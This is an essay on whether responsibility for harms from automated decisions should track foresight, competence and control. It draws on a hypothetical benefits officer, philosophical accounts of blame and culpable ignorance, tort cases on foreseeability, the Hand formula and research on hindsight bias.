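# Whether responsibility for automated decisions should follow foresight, competence and control

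## What it means for responsibility to follow information, competence and control

Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use software to make or propose decisions about people, and they often have a person approve what it proposes. When such a decision does harm, several people and institutions have usually contributed, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to divide responsibility among them. One answer, the tracking claim, is that responsibility should follow what an agent could foresee, the competence and time it had, and the control it exercised. The idea is much older than computers, and a large part of criminal law rests on it.

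Suppose a benefits officer checks refusals that an automated system has drafted, and has to approve or reject one every minute. Most are correct, but she approves a wrong one, and it ruins the claimant. She made the decision, but other people shaped it. Her manager set the quota, their agency bought the system, and the developer built it and was in the best position to measure how often it goes wrong. This case is invented, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and concludes that no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the denial of food there.

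### The senses of "responsible"

Each of the people behind the refusal could say both "I was responsible" and "I was not responsible" without contradiction, because the word has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because of his post. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, although he said the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts found him criminally responsible for negligence and, in a civil case, responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart drew four senses from the story: role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility.

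Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's list for automated systems. They start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and ask what kind of actor A is (an AI system, an individual or an institution), in which sense A is responsible, and for what. They keep Hart's causal, role and liability responsibility, assume that the people involved have the necessary mental capacities, and add moral responsibility as a separate entry. In their scheme, an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but it has no duties and is neither liable nor blameworthy.

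In the benefits case, it matters a good deal what each person is responsible for. The officer is responsible for approving one refusal. The manager is responsible for a decision about workload that affects every refusal in the queue. The developer is responsible for the design, and perhaps for an omission, if nobody tested the system on claimants like this one. These responsibilities have only their consequence in common, the claimant's ruin.

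Causal responsibility is the easiest kind of responsibility to have. For Porter and colleagues, something does not have to be the main cause of a result to be causally responsible for it. They use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The system's output, the officer's approval and the agency's purchase all meet this test. The manager's quota meets it only if the officer missed the error because she was rushed. A cause is not always to blame, however. In Johnson's example, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes the crash but may be wholly blameless. Moral responsibility also does not grow with the size of the causal contribution. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points to parents, who can be morally responsible for what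 follows from a young child's mischief although they were not its primary cause.

Prospective responsibility is a duty, usually attached to a role, to prevent some harm. The duty exists whether or not the harm occurs. The officer has such a duty towards the people whose refusals appear on her screen. The manager must set a workload that allows officers to do their work, the agency must buy a system fit for its purpose, and the developer must test it. People are often at fault afterwards because they failed in such a duty, as with Johnson's night guard, who forgets to check a bank's door and so lets a burglar in.

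Someone is retrospectively responsible when others may rightly hold them to account for something that has happened. Blame, answerability and liability are distinct. Answerability means owing others an explanation or justification, and blameworthiness means deserving their blame or resentment. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, Duff (2009) imagines an owner who finds her parked car badly damaged and a driver who admits that he hit it. A fair-minded owner expects an explanation before she blames him, and may criticise him if he walks off without giving one. He might offer a justification (he swerved to spare a child) or an excuse (the steering failed although he had looked after the car). She may blame him if the explanation is poor, for example if he swerved to spare a snail or never had the steering checked. For Duff, being answerable creates a presumption of blameworthiness, which a good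 answer defeats.

Accounts of responsibility differ on how much an agent must have known and controlled before others can demand an answer. Duff thinks that in ordinary moral life people must answer even for harm they cause by blameless accident, though their answer can be that it was an accident. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to explain oneself as the basic kind of responsibility and thinks that theories built around blame have undervalued it. Porter and colleagues are stricter, holding that a harm is morally attributable to someone, so that it is reasonable to ask for her reasons, only if she could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

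If nothing on the officer's screen could have revealed the error, she has nothing to answer for under Porter and colleagues' conditions. On Duff's view, she still owes the claimant an account of what she saw and how long she had to look at it. Duff's view seems closer to how people behave after accidents, and the officer's account would also be the best evidence against the quota. If he is right, the tracking claim is far more plausible about blame than about answerability.

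Someone is liable when the law requires them to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Duff also uses "liability" for moral blame, which obscures a difference that matters here. For negligence, the most widely used tort in common-law countries, Porter and colleagues list four elements: a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm that falls within the duty's scope. Either liability or blame can exist without the other. Duff points out that someone who breaks a vase through mere carelessness is to blame for it but has not committed criminal damage under English law, because that offence requires at least recklessness. Conversely, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence without being at fault, and under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that it did everything possible to prevent.

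### Knowledge and control, and why competence and time are separate

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility in the sense that makes blame fitting. The agent must have acted freely enough, which is the control condition, and she must have been aware of what she was doing, which is the knowledge condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), these philosophers take each condition to be necessary and the two together to be sufficient. Duff illustrates both with a guest who knocks over a Ming vase in a hallway. The guest is not to blame if a running child pushed him into it, or if somebody had just put the vase behind the door he opened. Duff traces both conditions to Aristotle, for whom force and ignorance made conduct non-voluntary.

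The encyclopedia entry illustrates the parts of the knowledge condition with a man who presses a button on a wall, starting a treadmill that a woman is standing on and breaking her arm. To be to blame for the injury, it seems, he must be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and his alternatives, although philosophers dispute each of these requirements. The benefits officer has much of this awareness. She knows that she is refusing people money, that a wrongful refusal can ruin someone, and that there is another button, but she does not know that this refusal is wrongful.

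To hold someone responsible for a consequence, many philosophers require only that it was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in their position would have anticipated harm of that kind. Whether a harm was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically it is described. The officer could foresee that some refusal in the month's queue would be wrong, but not which one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether such a general belief is enough.

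The conditions also overlap. Porter agrees with the philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless that the kind of control responsibility requires already involves some awareness. Automation can make both harder to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that the designers of an automated decision system set in advance how it should decide and rarely see how its decisions affect people, while users see only part of what the system computes.

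Responsibility in the benefits case depends on competence as well as knowledge and control. Competence means the skills, training and mental capacities that an agent needs to use the information and judge the case well. Suppose that the claimant's full file is one click away and the "reject" button works. The officer can get the information and stop the refusal, so a crude reading of the knowledge and control conditions puts her at fault even if she never learned to read a medical assessment. Judging well also takes time. A highly competent officer who has one minute to read a file that takes ten is in much the same position as an untrained colleague.

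Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, give a theoretical reason for the separation. On their account, responsibility consists of normative competence, meaning cognitive and volitional capacities, and situational control, which concerns the circumstances in which the agent has to use them. Both rest on the idea that blame and punishment presuppose a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. The officer's trouble is mostly in her situation. Moral philosophers, they think, tend to concentrate on the capacities and overlook the situation, which writers on criminal law have taken more seriously.

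Hart's capacity responsibility cannot substitute for competence. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, describes its core as the capacities to grasp the considerations that bear on one's action and to direct one's own behaviour. Almost every adult has these general capacities, but an officer can have them in full and still be unable to tell a sound medical assessment from a bad one. Distinguishing a lack of competence from a lack of time also matters in practice, because in the example the agency would have to address the first with training and the manager would have to address the second with a lower quota.

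### Three strengths of the tracking claim

People who say that responsibility should follow foresight and control may mean different things, and someone can accept some of these claims without accepting the rest.

Under the most modest version, nobody is to blame beyond what they could foresee and control. If no reasonable officer could have caught the error in a minute, the officer who missed it is not to blame for the claimant's ruin, even though catching errors was her job. This limit rules out treating her as what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. It leaves open whether anyone else is to blame.

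A stronger version is that responsibility rises with information, competence and control. If two people contributed to the same refusal, the one with more of all three bears more responsibility for it. Porter and colleagues accept something close to this when they allow that an operator may bear some but not all of the fault. Accepting the limit does not commit anyone to degrees of responsibility, since one could hold that whoever passes a certain threshold of foresight and control is fully to blame.

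Degrees of responsibility are hard to compare when one person has more information and another has more control. Suppose the developer knows that the system wrongly refuses two claimants in every thousand but has no power over today's claims, while the officer can stop any single refusal but has never heard of the error rate. Ranking their responsibility requires deciding how much information counts relative to control. A smaller share for the officer also does not automatically mean a larger one for the manager, whose responsibility depends on what the manager knew and could do.

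The most demanding version applies before anything has gone wrong. It requires the people who assign roles to give anyone responsible for preventing a harm the means to prevent it. A manager may not make the officer the safeguard against wrongful refusals and then allow her a minute for each. Porter and colleagues propose criteria of this sort for a fair role: it should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the actor's capabilities and support, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. A role that expects someone to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously is their example of one that is unachievable. The officer's role does badly on the last two criteria, since the quota leaves no time for careful checking and makes such checking conflict with her duty to keep up.

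The EU's AI Act includes a version of this demand. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. The paper argues that until late 2027 only contracts will determine whether the human safeguard is real, if anything does.

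*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets more detailed requirements: training that includes cases the system gets wrong, information about the system's confidence and limits at the moment of decision, and no career penalty for overriding it when performance is measured by throughput. The officer lacks this last protection if her manager counts only completed cases. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without genuine judgement, is not an overseer at all.

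Fairness, guidance for action and deterrence all support the claim that responsibility should follow information, competence and control. Blame and punishment are burdens, so people should have had a real chance to avoid them. An agent can act only on what she knows or could find out beforehand, and the threat of a penalty cannot deter people who could not have acted differently. But the claim faces difficulties with people who deliberately avoided finding out, and with the part that luck plays in whether carelessness harms anyone. It also faces responsibility gaps, which are harms for which it seems that someone should be responsible although nobody meets the conditions. And legislators sometimes choose strict liability deliberately, because fault is hard to prove and a law that depends on proving it may deter too little.

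## What could be foreseen before the decision

Anyone who reviews a harmful decision afterwards knows which of the possible outcomes happened, and often why. The tracking claim requires reviewers to set that knowledge aside and judge by prospective information, meaning what the agent knew, or could reasonably have found out, before the decision. People can act only on that information when they decide, so the benefits officer could not use a rule to approve exactly those refusals that later prove correct. Judging by outcomes would also reward reckless guesses that happened to succeed.

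### When the right choice is certain not to be the best

The standard example in philosophy is a medical case from Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Jill, a doctor, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would certainly cure him partially. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill's evidence does not show which. If she gives him nothing, he will become permanently incurable. Michael Zimmerman later valued a complete cure at 50, a partial cure at 40, permanent illness at 0 and death at −100, as Smith (2011) sets out in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*.

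The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For drug A, that is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25.

| Choice | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure or death, equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure, certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure or death, equally likely | −25 | −100 |
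| No drug | Permanent illness, certain | 0 | 0 |

Jill should clearly give drug B, although she knows that either A or C would be better. This holds even if the odds are not exactly even. With these values, A becomes a better choice than B only if the probability p that A is the cure is above 14/15, or about 93%, because 50p − 100(1 − p) must exceed 40. If she gave John drug A and he recovered, he would have been lucky, and she would still have decided badly.

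Zimmerman uses the case to choose between two views of moral obligation. On the objective view, an agent ought to do whatever is in fact best. On the prospective view, she ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value given the evidence available to her. (His term is "expectable value", which also allows for her uncertainty about what is valuable.) He assumes that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. A conscientious Jill would give drug B, but if the objective view were true, she would know that giving B was wrong. Zimmerman concludes that the objective view is false.

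The best argument for the objective view comes from advice. Suppose a colleague who has seen a new test result tells Jill that she ought to give drug A. He seems to be telling her something true that she wanted to know. If the prospective view is correct, his statement was false when he began to speak, because her evidence still favoured B, and it became true only because he said it. People who look for more evidence usually think they are finding out what they ought to do, not changing it. The benefits case also supports the objective view. A claimant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to her money whatever the officer could have known, and a tribunal can overturn the refusal without finding the officer at fault.

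Defenders of the objective view can still explain Jill's choice by distinguishing two senses of "ought". Objectively, she ought to give A, but subjectively, given what she believes about her options, she ought to give B. Zimmerman objects that Jill needs a single answer to the one question she asked.

Smith thinks that his argument fails. In her example, Jill has strong philosophical evidence for the objective view, so she is 99.998% confident that giving B is wrong. Jill should still give B. If a conscientious person may take such a high risk of acting wrongly, it is hard to see why the last 0.002% should matter.

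Smith's more damaging objection turns Zimmerman's reasoning against Zimmerman's own prospective view. Harry, another doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose one of two treatments, and he has no idea how probable the outcomes are. If he does nothing, the worst result has a value of −30, because the patient could keep the tremor and lose the use of a foot. With either treatment, she could lose the use of a hand, and the worst results are −110 and −160. A reliable senior colleague tells Harry only that doing nothing does not have the greatest expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, knowing that the prospective view condemns this. By Zimmerman's logic, the prospective view would then be false as well. Zimmerman answers that Harry ought to do whatever is prospectively best, even if he doesn't know what that is, and admits that this is unhelpful.

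Smith's objection seems right, but it defeats only an argument for the prospective view, and the tracking claim can be true even if that view is false. Jill is blameless on both the objective and the prospective view. On the objective view, she acts wrongly in giving B but has what Duff calls an excuse, because she could not have known better. On the prospective view, she does nothing wrong and has, in Duff's terms, a justification.

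The benefits officer has the same problem as Harry. Smith points out that some agents lack the time, information or cognitive skill to work out what is prospectively best, even from the evidence they have. The officer has a minute for each file, so she cannot weigh probabilities and values. The most that anyone can fairly ask of her may be to follow a simple rule, such as returning any refusal that lacks a medical report.

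Prospective information includes what an agent could reasonably have found out. Suppose that, in the drug case, Jill could run a test to learn which of A and C is the cure. She could then count on an outcome worth 50 instead of 40, so she should run the test if its delay, expense and discomfort come to less than 10. If they come to more, she should give B without testing. An agent who skips an easy and obvious inquiry cannot simply plead that she did not know, because her ignorance may be her fault.

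### What a reasonable person would have foreseen

Some legal rules require that the defendant actually foresaw the harm. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to burn itself out, and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions for reckless damage because the prosecution had to show that the boys themselves were aware of a risk that almost any adult would have seen.

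In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have foreseen it, even if the defendant did not. Many philosophers apply the same standard to blame, although Zimmerman, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires an actual belief. An officer who has approved thousands of refusals may have stopped thinking about errors. Her inattention would clear her if responsibility required actual foresight, but not if foreseeability is enough, because a reasonable officer would remember that some of the refusals are wrong.

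*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) recounts that early English law made wrongdoers liable for the direct consequences of their acts, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. English and American courts introduced foreseeability during the nineteenth century, as industry created new risks. American courts now consider it in deciding up to three questions: whether the defendant had a duty, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury (proximate cause).

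*Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928) concerned who could foreseeably be hurt. A railway guard accidentally made a package of fireworks fall, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty, because a duty extends only to people within the foreseeable zone of danger. Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to people in general and that a jury should consider foreseeability when it decides about proximate cause. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, Abungu reports, but most American states keep it there. The difference matters to claimants because judges decide whether there was a duty and can end a case before a jury hears it.

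*The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961) concerned what kind of harm was foreseeable. A ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, held that the defendants were not liable for the fire, although anyone could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf. It rejected a 1921 English rule that made careless people liable for all the direct consequences of their carelessness.

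Five years later, the Privy Council heard a second claim about the same fire, from the owners of the damaged ships, and reached the opposite result. On the evidence in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. Since nobody had a good reason to discharge the oil, even a small risk was enough for liability. Foreseeability depended on what the parties proved about the state of knowledge in 1951.

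*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows that the exact course of events does not have to be foreseeable for a defendant to be liable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing with a lamp when it fell into the hole and the paraffin vapour exploded. He fell in and was severely burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury to a child playing with a lamp, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

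Creating a foreseeable risk is not always negligent, because almost everything people do carries some risk. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the loss if the harm occurs. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

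The benefits agency could use the formula to decide whether officers should have ten minutes for each file instead of one. Suppose that two in every thousand drafted refusals are wrong, that the longer reading would catch half of these, and that the nine extra minutes cost £4.50 in wages. Suppose also that a wrongful refusal costs the claimant £8,000 in debt, lost housing and illness. The longer reading then has a 0.001 probability of preventing a wrongful refusal, so it saves £8 per file on average and costs £4.50. By Hand's test, the agency is negligent if it doesn't give officers the extra time.

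If the average loss is only £3,000, the longer reading saves £3 on average but costs £4.50, so the agency may leave it out. It may still have to check some files more carefully. Suppose that a tenth of the files contain four-fifths of the errors and that the agency can tell which files these are. In that group, 16 in every thousand refusals are wrong. Ten minutes of reading has a 0.008 probability of preventing a wrongful refusal, which saves £24 on average for the same £4.50. The agency can calculate this without foreseeing which claimant will suffer, but somebody has to have measured the error rate.

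Abungu cites a critic of the formula, the legal scholar Gregory Keating, who argues that people should prevent physical harm as far as is reasonably possible, not merely as far as a cost-benefit analysis would justify. In the benefits case, the agency saves the money and the claimant bears the loss, so simply adding up gains and losses seems less fair. The claimant might also be unable to sue for negligence. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, the English Court of Appeal held that an officer who refused unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care, because the claimant could appeal against the decision. The formula is still a useful test of whether the agency took reasonable care, even where no court would enforce it.

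### How specifically to describe the harm

The officer could foresee that some refusals would be wrong, but not which ones. At one a minute, she gets through about 8,000 refusals a month. At two errors per thousand, any given refusal has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, but about 16 of the month's refusals will be wrong.

In cases about AI systems, Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to point to the particular chain of events. Older English cases support both approaches. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided a year after *Hughes*, a worker was burned when an asbestos-cement cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later. He lost because the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a foreseeable splash. He could have won if the judges had described the harm as "burns from the vat",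 as the House of Lords had described Hughes's injuries as burns from a lamp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief about an event of exactly the kind that occurred, while John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini accept a more general belief, such as that someone would be hurt.

Much recent legal writing on AI is about which description to choose. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that when systems act in ways nobody programmed, it is doubtful what their developers could foresee. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* attributes many of the hard problems in this area to a "foreseeability gap", because AI systems make errors people would not expect. It proposes basing liability on the reason for each failure. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) takes nearly the opposite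 position on the invented citations lawyers have submitted to courts. It argues that if fabrication follows from a model's design and input text, it is a foreseeable engineering risk, and a lawyer cannot call it an unimaginable surprise.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is backed by the Ministry of Justice, expects English courts to extend existing doctrines to AI gradually and by analogy. The courts are likely to draw on *Hughes* and *Doughty*, among other cases, and these two support different conclusions.

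Abungu thinks American courts should use the general description when they decide whether there was a duty of care. He wants them to accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended), and to leave the details of the accident for the jury to consider when it decides breach and proximate cause. His main reason is that developers chose to build systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. They could have used simpler, more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but preferred accuracy and efficiency. He answers the objection that the whole industry builds systems this way by arguing that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

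This is a good argument against treating unpredictability as a complete defence. It is a weaker argument that the developer was at fault, because choosing an unpredictable method is careless only if a more predictable one would have worked acceptably. A decision tree, for example, might handle income thresholds well but be useless at reading a doctor's letter. Abungu also limits his proposal to personal injury, so it would help the claimant only if the refusal damaged her physical or mental health.

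A description of the harm can be too general or too specific to test foreseeability. If "something will go wrong" is specific enough, every accident is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer separates careful people from careless ones. If the description must include the particular claimant, document and misreading, nothing is foreseeable and nobody is ever negligent. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that a general description can establish a duty of care but does not settle how to divide fault between several parties.

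A sensible way to choose is to take the description that is specific enough for the agent to act on with a reasonable precaution. The harm should also be one that this precaution was meant to prevent. A lawyer does not have to foresee which citation a model will invent, because looking up every citation catches any invented one. For the developer of the benefits system, "some errors" is too general, since the only precaution against them is not to sell the product. "Errors on handwritten medical assessments" is specific enough to test for. The manager needs to foresee only that officers with a minute per file will miss more errors than officers with ten. The officer needs some sign in the file that this refusal is doubtful, and if there was none, the month's 16 errors gave her no reason to question this one.

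This approach also helps divide fault, because each party answers for a different forecast. Someone must still judge whether it was reasonable to expect testing on handwritten assessments before anyone knew they caused problems, and lawyers will argue about that too.

The people who could take precautions often lack the knowledge they need. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation makes organisations responsible on the assumption that they can predict and control the risks of their activities. Developers and users of AI systems each have only part of the necessary knowledge, and some risks arise only when several companies' products interact, so nobody knows of them until the system is in use. Reed and colleagues conclude that basing responsibility on people's ability to foresee and control risks may become increasingly unworkable.

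The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay with a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and held that those who use such a system's output are responsible for doing so. Officials may not have been able to foresee which applicants the system would mark, but they could foresee that a system they did not understand might treat some groups unfairly. They could also have compared its results across groups before relying on them.

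### Reconstructing foresight afterwards

Courts and inquiries have to judge what was foreseeable when they already know what happened, and people do this badly. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows that it occurred. His participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probabilities of four possible endings. Some were told that one of the endings had happened. Those told that the British had won gave that outcome a probability of about 57% on average, compared with about 34% among participants who were told no ending. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the bias remained. Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2021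 with almost 900 participants and again found a clear bias.

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked participants whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter in case of a flood, and told them the precaution was justified if the chance of a flood was above 10%. One group weighed the evidence as if at a hearing beforehand, and 24% favoured the precaution. Another group considered the same evidence as jurors after a flood had damaged a neighbour's property, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and advised them to think about other ways events could have gone. In that group, 56% found the city negligent, so the warning made almost no difference.

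The participants were not judges, and judges may sometimes do better. In a 2011 study by Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich, more than 900 American judges considered whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. Judges who knew that the search had turned up evidence ruled much like those who had to decide beforehand. However, judges have detailed precedents about searches, and the question of what a reasonable person would have anticipated is much less precisely defined. Abungu reports that American courts tell juries to consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The results from Kamin and Rachlinski's third group suggest that such instructions may not be enough.

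Hindsight will work against the benefits officer. Once the members of an inquiry know that the refusal was wrong and have found the line in the file that proves it, the line will look obvious to them. They will have spent days reading one file, while she read hundreds in a day.

Reliably dated records can settle who knew what and when, which memory cannot do once people have reason to defend themselves. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that American courts already use manufacturers' internal risk assessments as evidence of which hazards were known or knowable. They would treat an AI system's own predictions and risk scores likewise, so that a developer could not call a harm unforeseeable if its product had flagged the risk. A dated test report can also fix in advance how specifically an error is described. If the developer wrote before the sale that the system often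 misread handwritten assessments, it cannot later call such an error a freak event. If its tests covered handwriting thoroughly and found nothing, a claimant will find it harder to argue that the weakness was obvious.

A good record of the facts does not remove hindsight bias. Fischhoff's participants all read the same account of the war, and Kamin and Rachlinski's groups considered the same evidence about the flood, but they differed in whether they knew the outcome. A more useful record would contain a judgement made before the outcome was known, including the probability someone assigned to the harm, the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. An inquiry can also mix the file in with ordinary refusals and give other officers a minute to review each one, without telling them what happened. If only two officers in fifty notice the error, it is hard to argue that any reasonable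 officer would have caught it.

Records of what an organisation knew are also poor evidence of what it could have found out. A risk score may have been logged without reaching anyone who could act on it, and a system that flags a third of all cases gives little warning about any of them. People who expect a lawsuit may fill their files with vague warnings that cover every possible outcome, or avoid recording anything damaging. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence for holding an organisation liable, while minimal monitoring lets it plausibly claim ignorance. If an agency never measures its error rate, whether its ignorance excuses it depends on why it did not measure.

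## When not knowing is no excuse

Ignorance usually excuses people, but not if they are to blame for it. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, and the standard analysis comes from a 1983 paper by Holly Smith, who also devised the case of Harry and the tremor. As Timpe explains in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Smith divides such cases into two acts. The agent first fails to improve her knowledge or makes it worse, which Smith calls the benighting act, and later does wrong because of what she does not know.

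Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* takes an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. A surgeon does not check a patient's updated chart just before operating, though standard practice requires it, and so she orders type B blood for a type A patient. Failing to check is the benighting act, and ordering the transfusion is the unwitting wrong. In the benefits case, the agency performs a benighting act if it decides not to measure how often its system wrongly refuses people, and the officer performs one if she does not open the claimant's full file, which is one click away.

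### The regress argument

Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy argue that benighting acts rarely make anyone blameworthy. Their argument has four premises:

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it results from an earlier act or omission for which they are to blame.
3. They are to blame for that earlier act only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or were to blame for not knowing.
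4. People seldom neglect to inform themselves while knowing that this is wrong.

If all four are true, most people who do wrong unwittingly are blameless.

The argument starts from the idea that people cannot deliberately avoid a wrong they do not know they are doing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a pilot who begins to take off without releasing the gust lock, a device that holds a parked plane's control surfaces still. She seems blameworthy only if she is to blame for not knowing that the lock was on. Blame for ignorance must come from an earlier act, because nobody can decide at will what to believe. The surgeon cannot choose to believe that her patient is type A, but she can choose to read the chart.

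The regress begins because ignorance can excuse a benighting act just as it can excuse any other. Suppose the surgeon forgot about the chart. She did not know she was neglecting anything, so she is to blame only if she is to blame for forgetting. Perhaps she is a forgetful person and should have asked a colleague to remind her. If she forgot that too, the same question arises about the earlier lapse. She is to blame only if these lapses trace back to something she did while consciously believing it to be wrong, all things considered.

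Zimmerman and Levy think such acts are rare, while Rosen argues that they are very hard to identify. Someone who knows she ought to check and does not bother looks much like someone who has convinced herself that the check is unnecessary, and Rosen doubts that people can tell the difference even in their own minds.

All three apply the argument to moral ignorance as well. If a manager sincerely but wrongly believes that quick decisions matter more than a few ruined claimants, they hold that his mistake excuses him unless he acquired it through some knowing fault. Rosen extends the excuse to people who know that an act is morally wrong but think that their own interests outweigh morality.

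The result is plausible for the benefits officer, who is blameless unless she at some point skipped a check she believed she ought to make. It is harder to accept for the agency. If its managers never thought about error rates, none of them is to blame, but a manager who worried about errors and did nothing might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several critics who object that people could then avoid blame by not thinking about whether they were acting wrongly.

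### How much awareness blame requires

The mildest reply keeps the structure of the argument but requires less awareness for blame. Ishtiyaque Haji imagines Tara, who drinks a third gin and tonic without considering whether she should. She still believes that getting drunk is wrong, and Haji thinks this is enough to blame her. Levy objects that people can reason only from what they have in mind at the time. Others, including Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, weaken the required belief, so that awareness of a real risk of acting wrongly can be enough.

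On this reply, the officer may be somewhat to blame, because she knows that a refusal she has barely read could be wrong. Some philosophers would blame her only if she also believed she had an acceptable alternative, and with a minute for each file, she may not have. The agency's managers have no such defence, because they know that any system of this kind makes mistakes, and they could find out how many.

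George Sher, Randolph Clarke and Rudy reject the awareness requirement altogether. Sher's example is Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and she returns to find it unconscious. She meant it no harm, and leaving it was not careless, since the pickup is normally quick. She still seems blameworthy, according to capacity views because she could and should have remembered the dog.

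Capacity theorists disagree about where the regress argument goes wrong. Clarke denies that blame for an act requires blame for the ignorance behind it. He thinks the ignorance need only fall below a standard suited to the agent's abilities and situation. Rudy accepts the requirement but denies that people control their ignorance only through earlier acts. On his account, someone directly controls whether she notices or remembers something if she has the necessary abilities and a fair opportunity to use them. Sher denies that blame requires control.

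Rudy presumes that normal adults have the abilities and the opportunity unless evidence suggests otherwise. The surgeon might, for example, have a disease that damages her memory, or be exhausted in her third consecutive 12-hour shift at an underfunded hospital. The benefits officer resembles the exhausted surgeon. A minute is not a fair opportunity to find an error deep in a file, although it may be enough to notice that a medical report is missing. The people who failed to measure the error rate had months to think of doing so, so on Rudy's account they are probably to blame even if it never crossed their minds.

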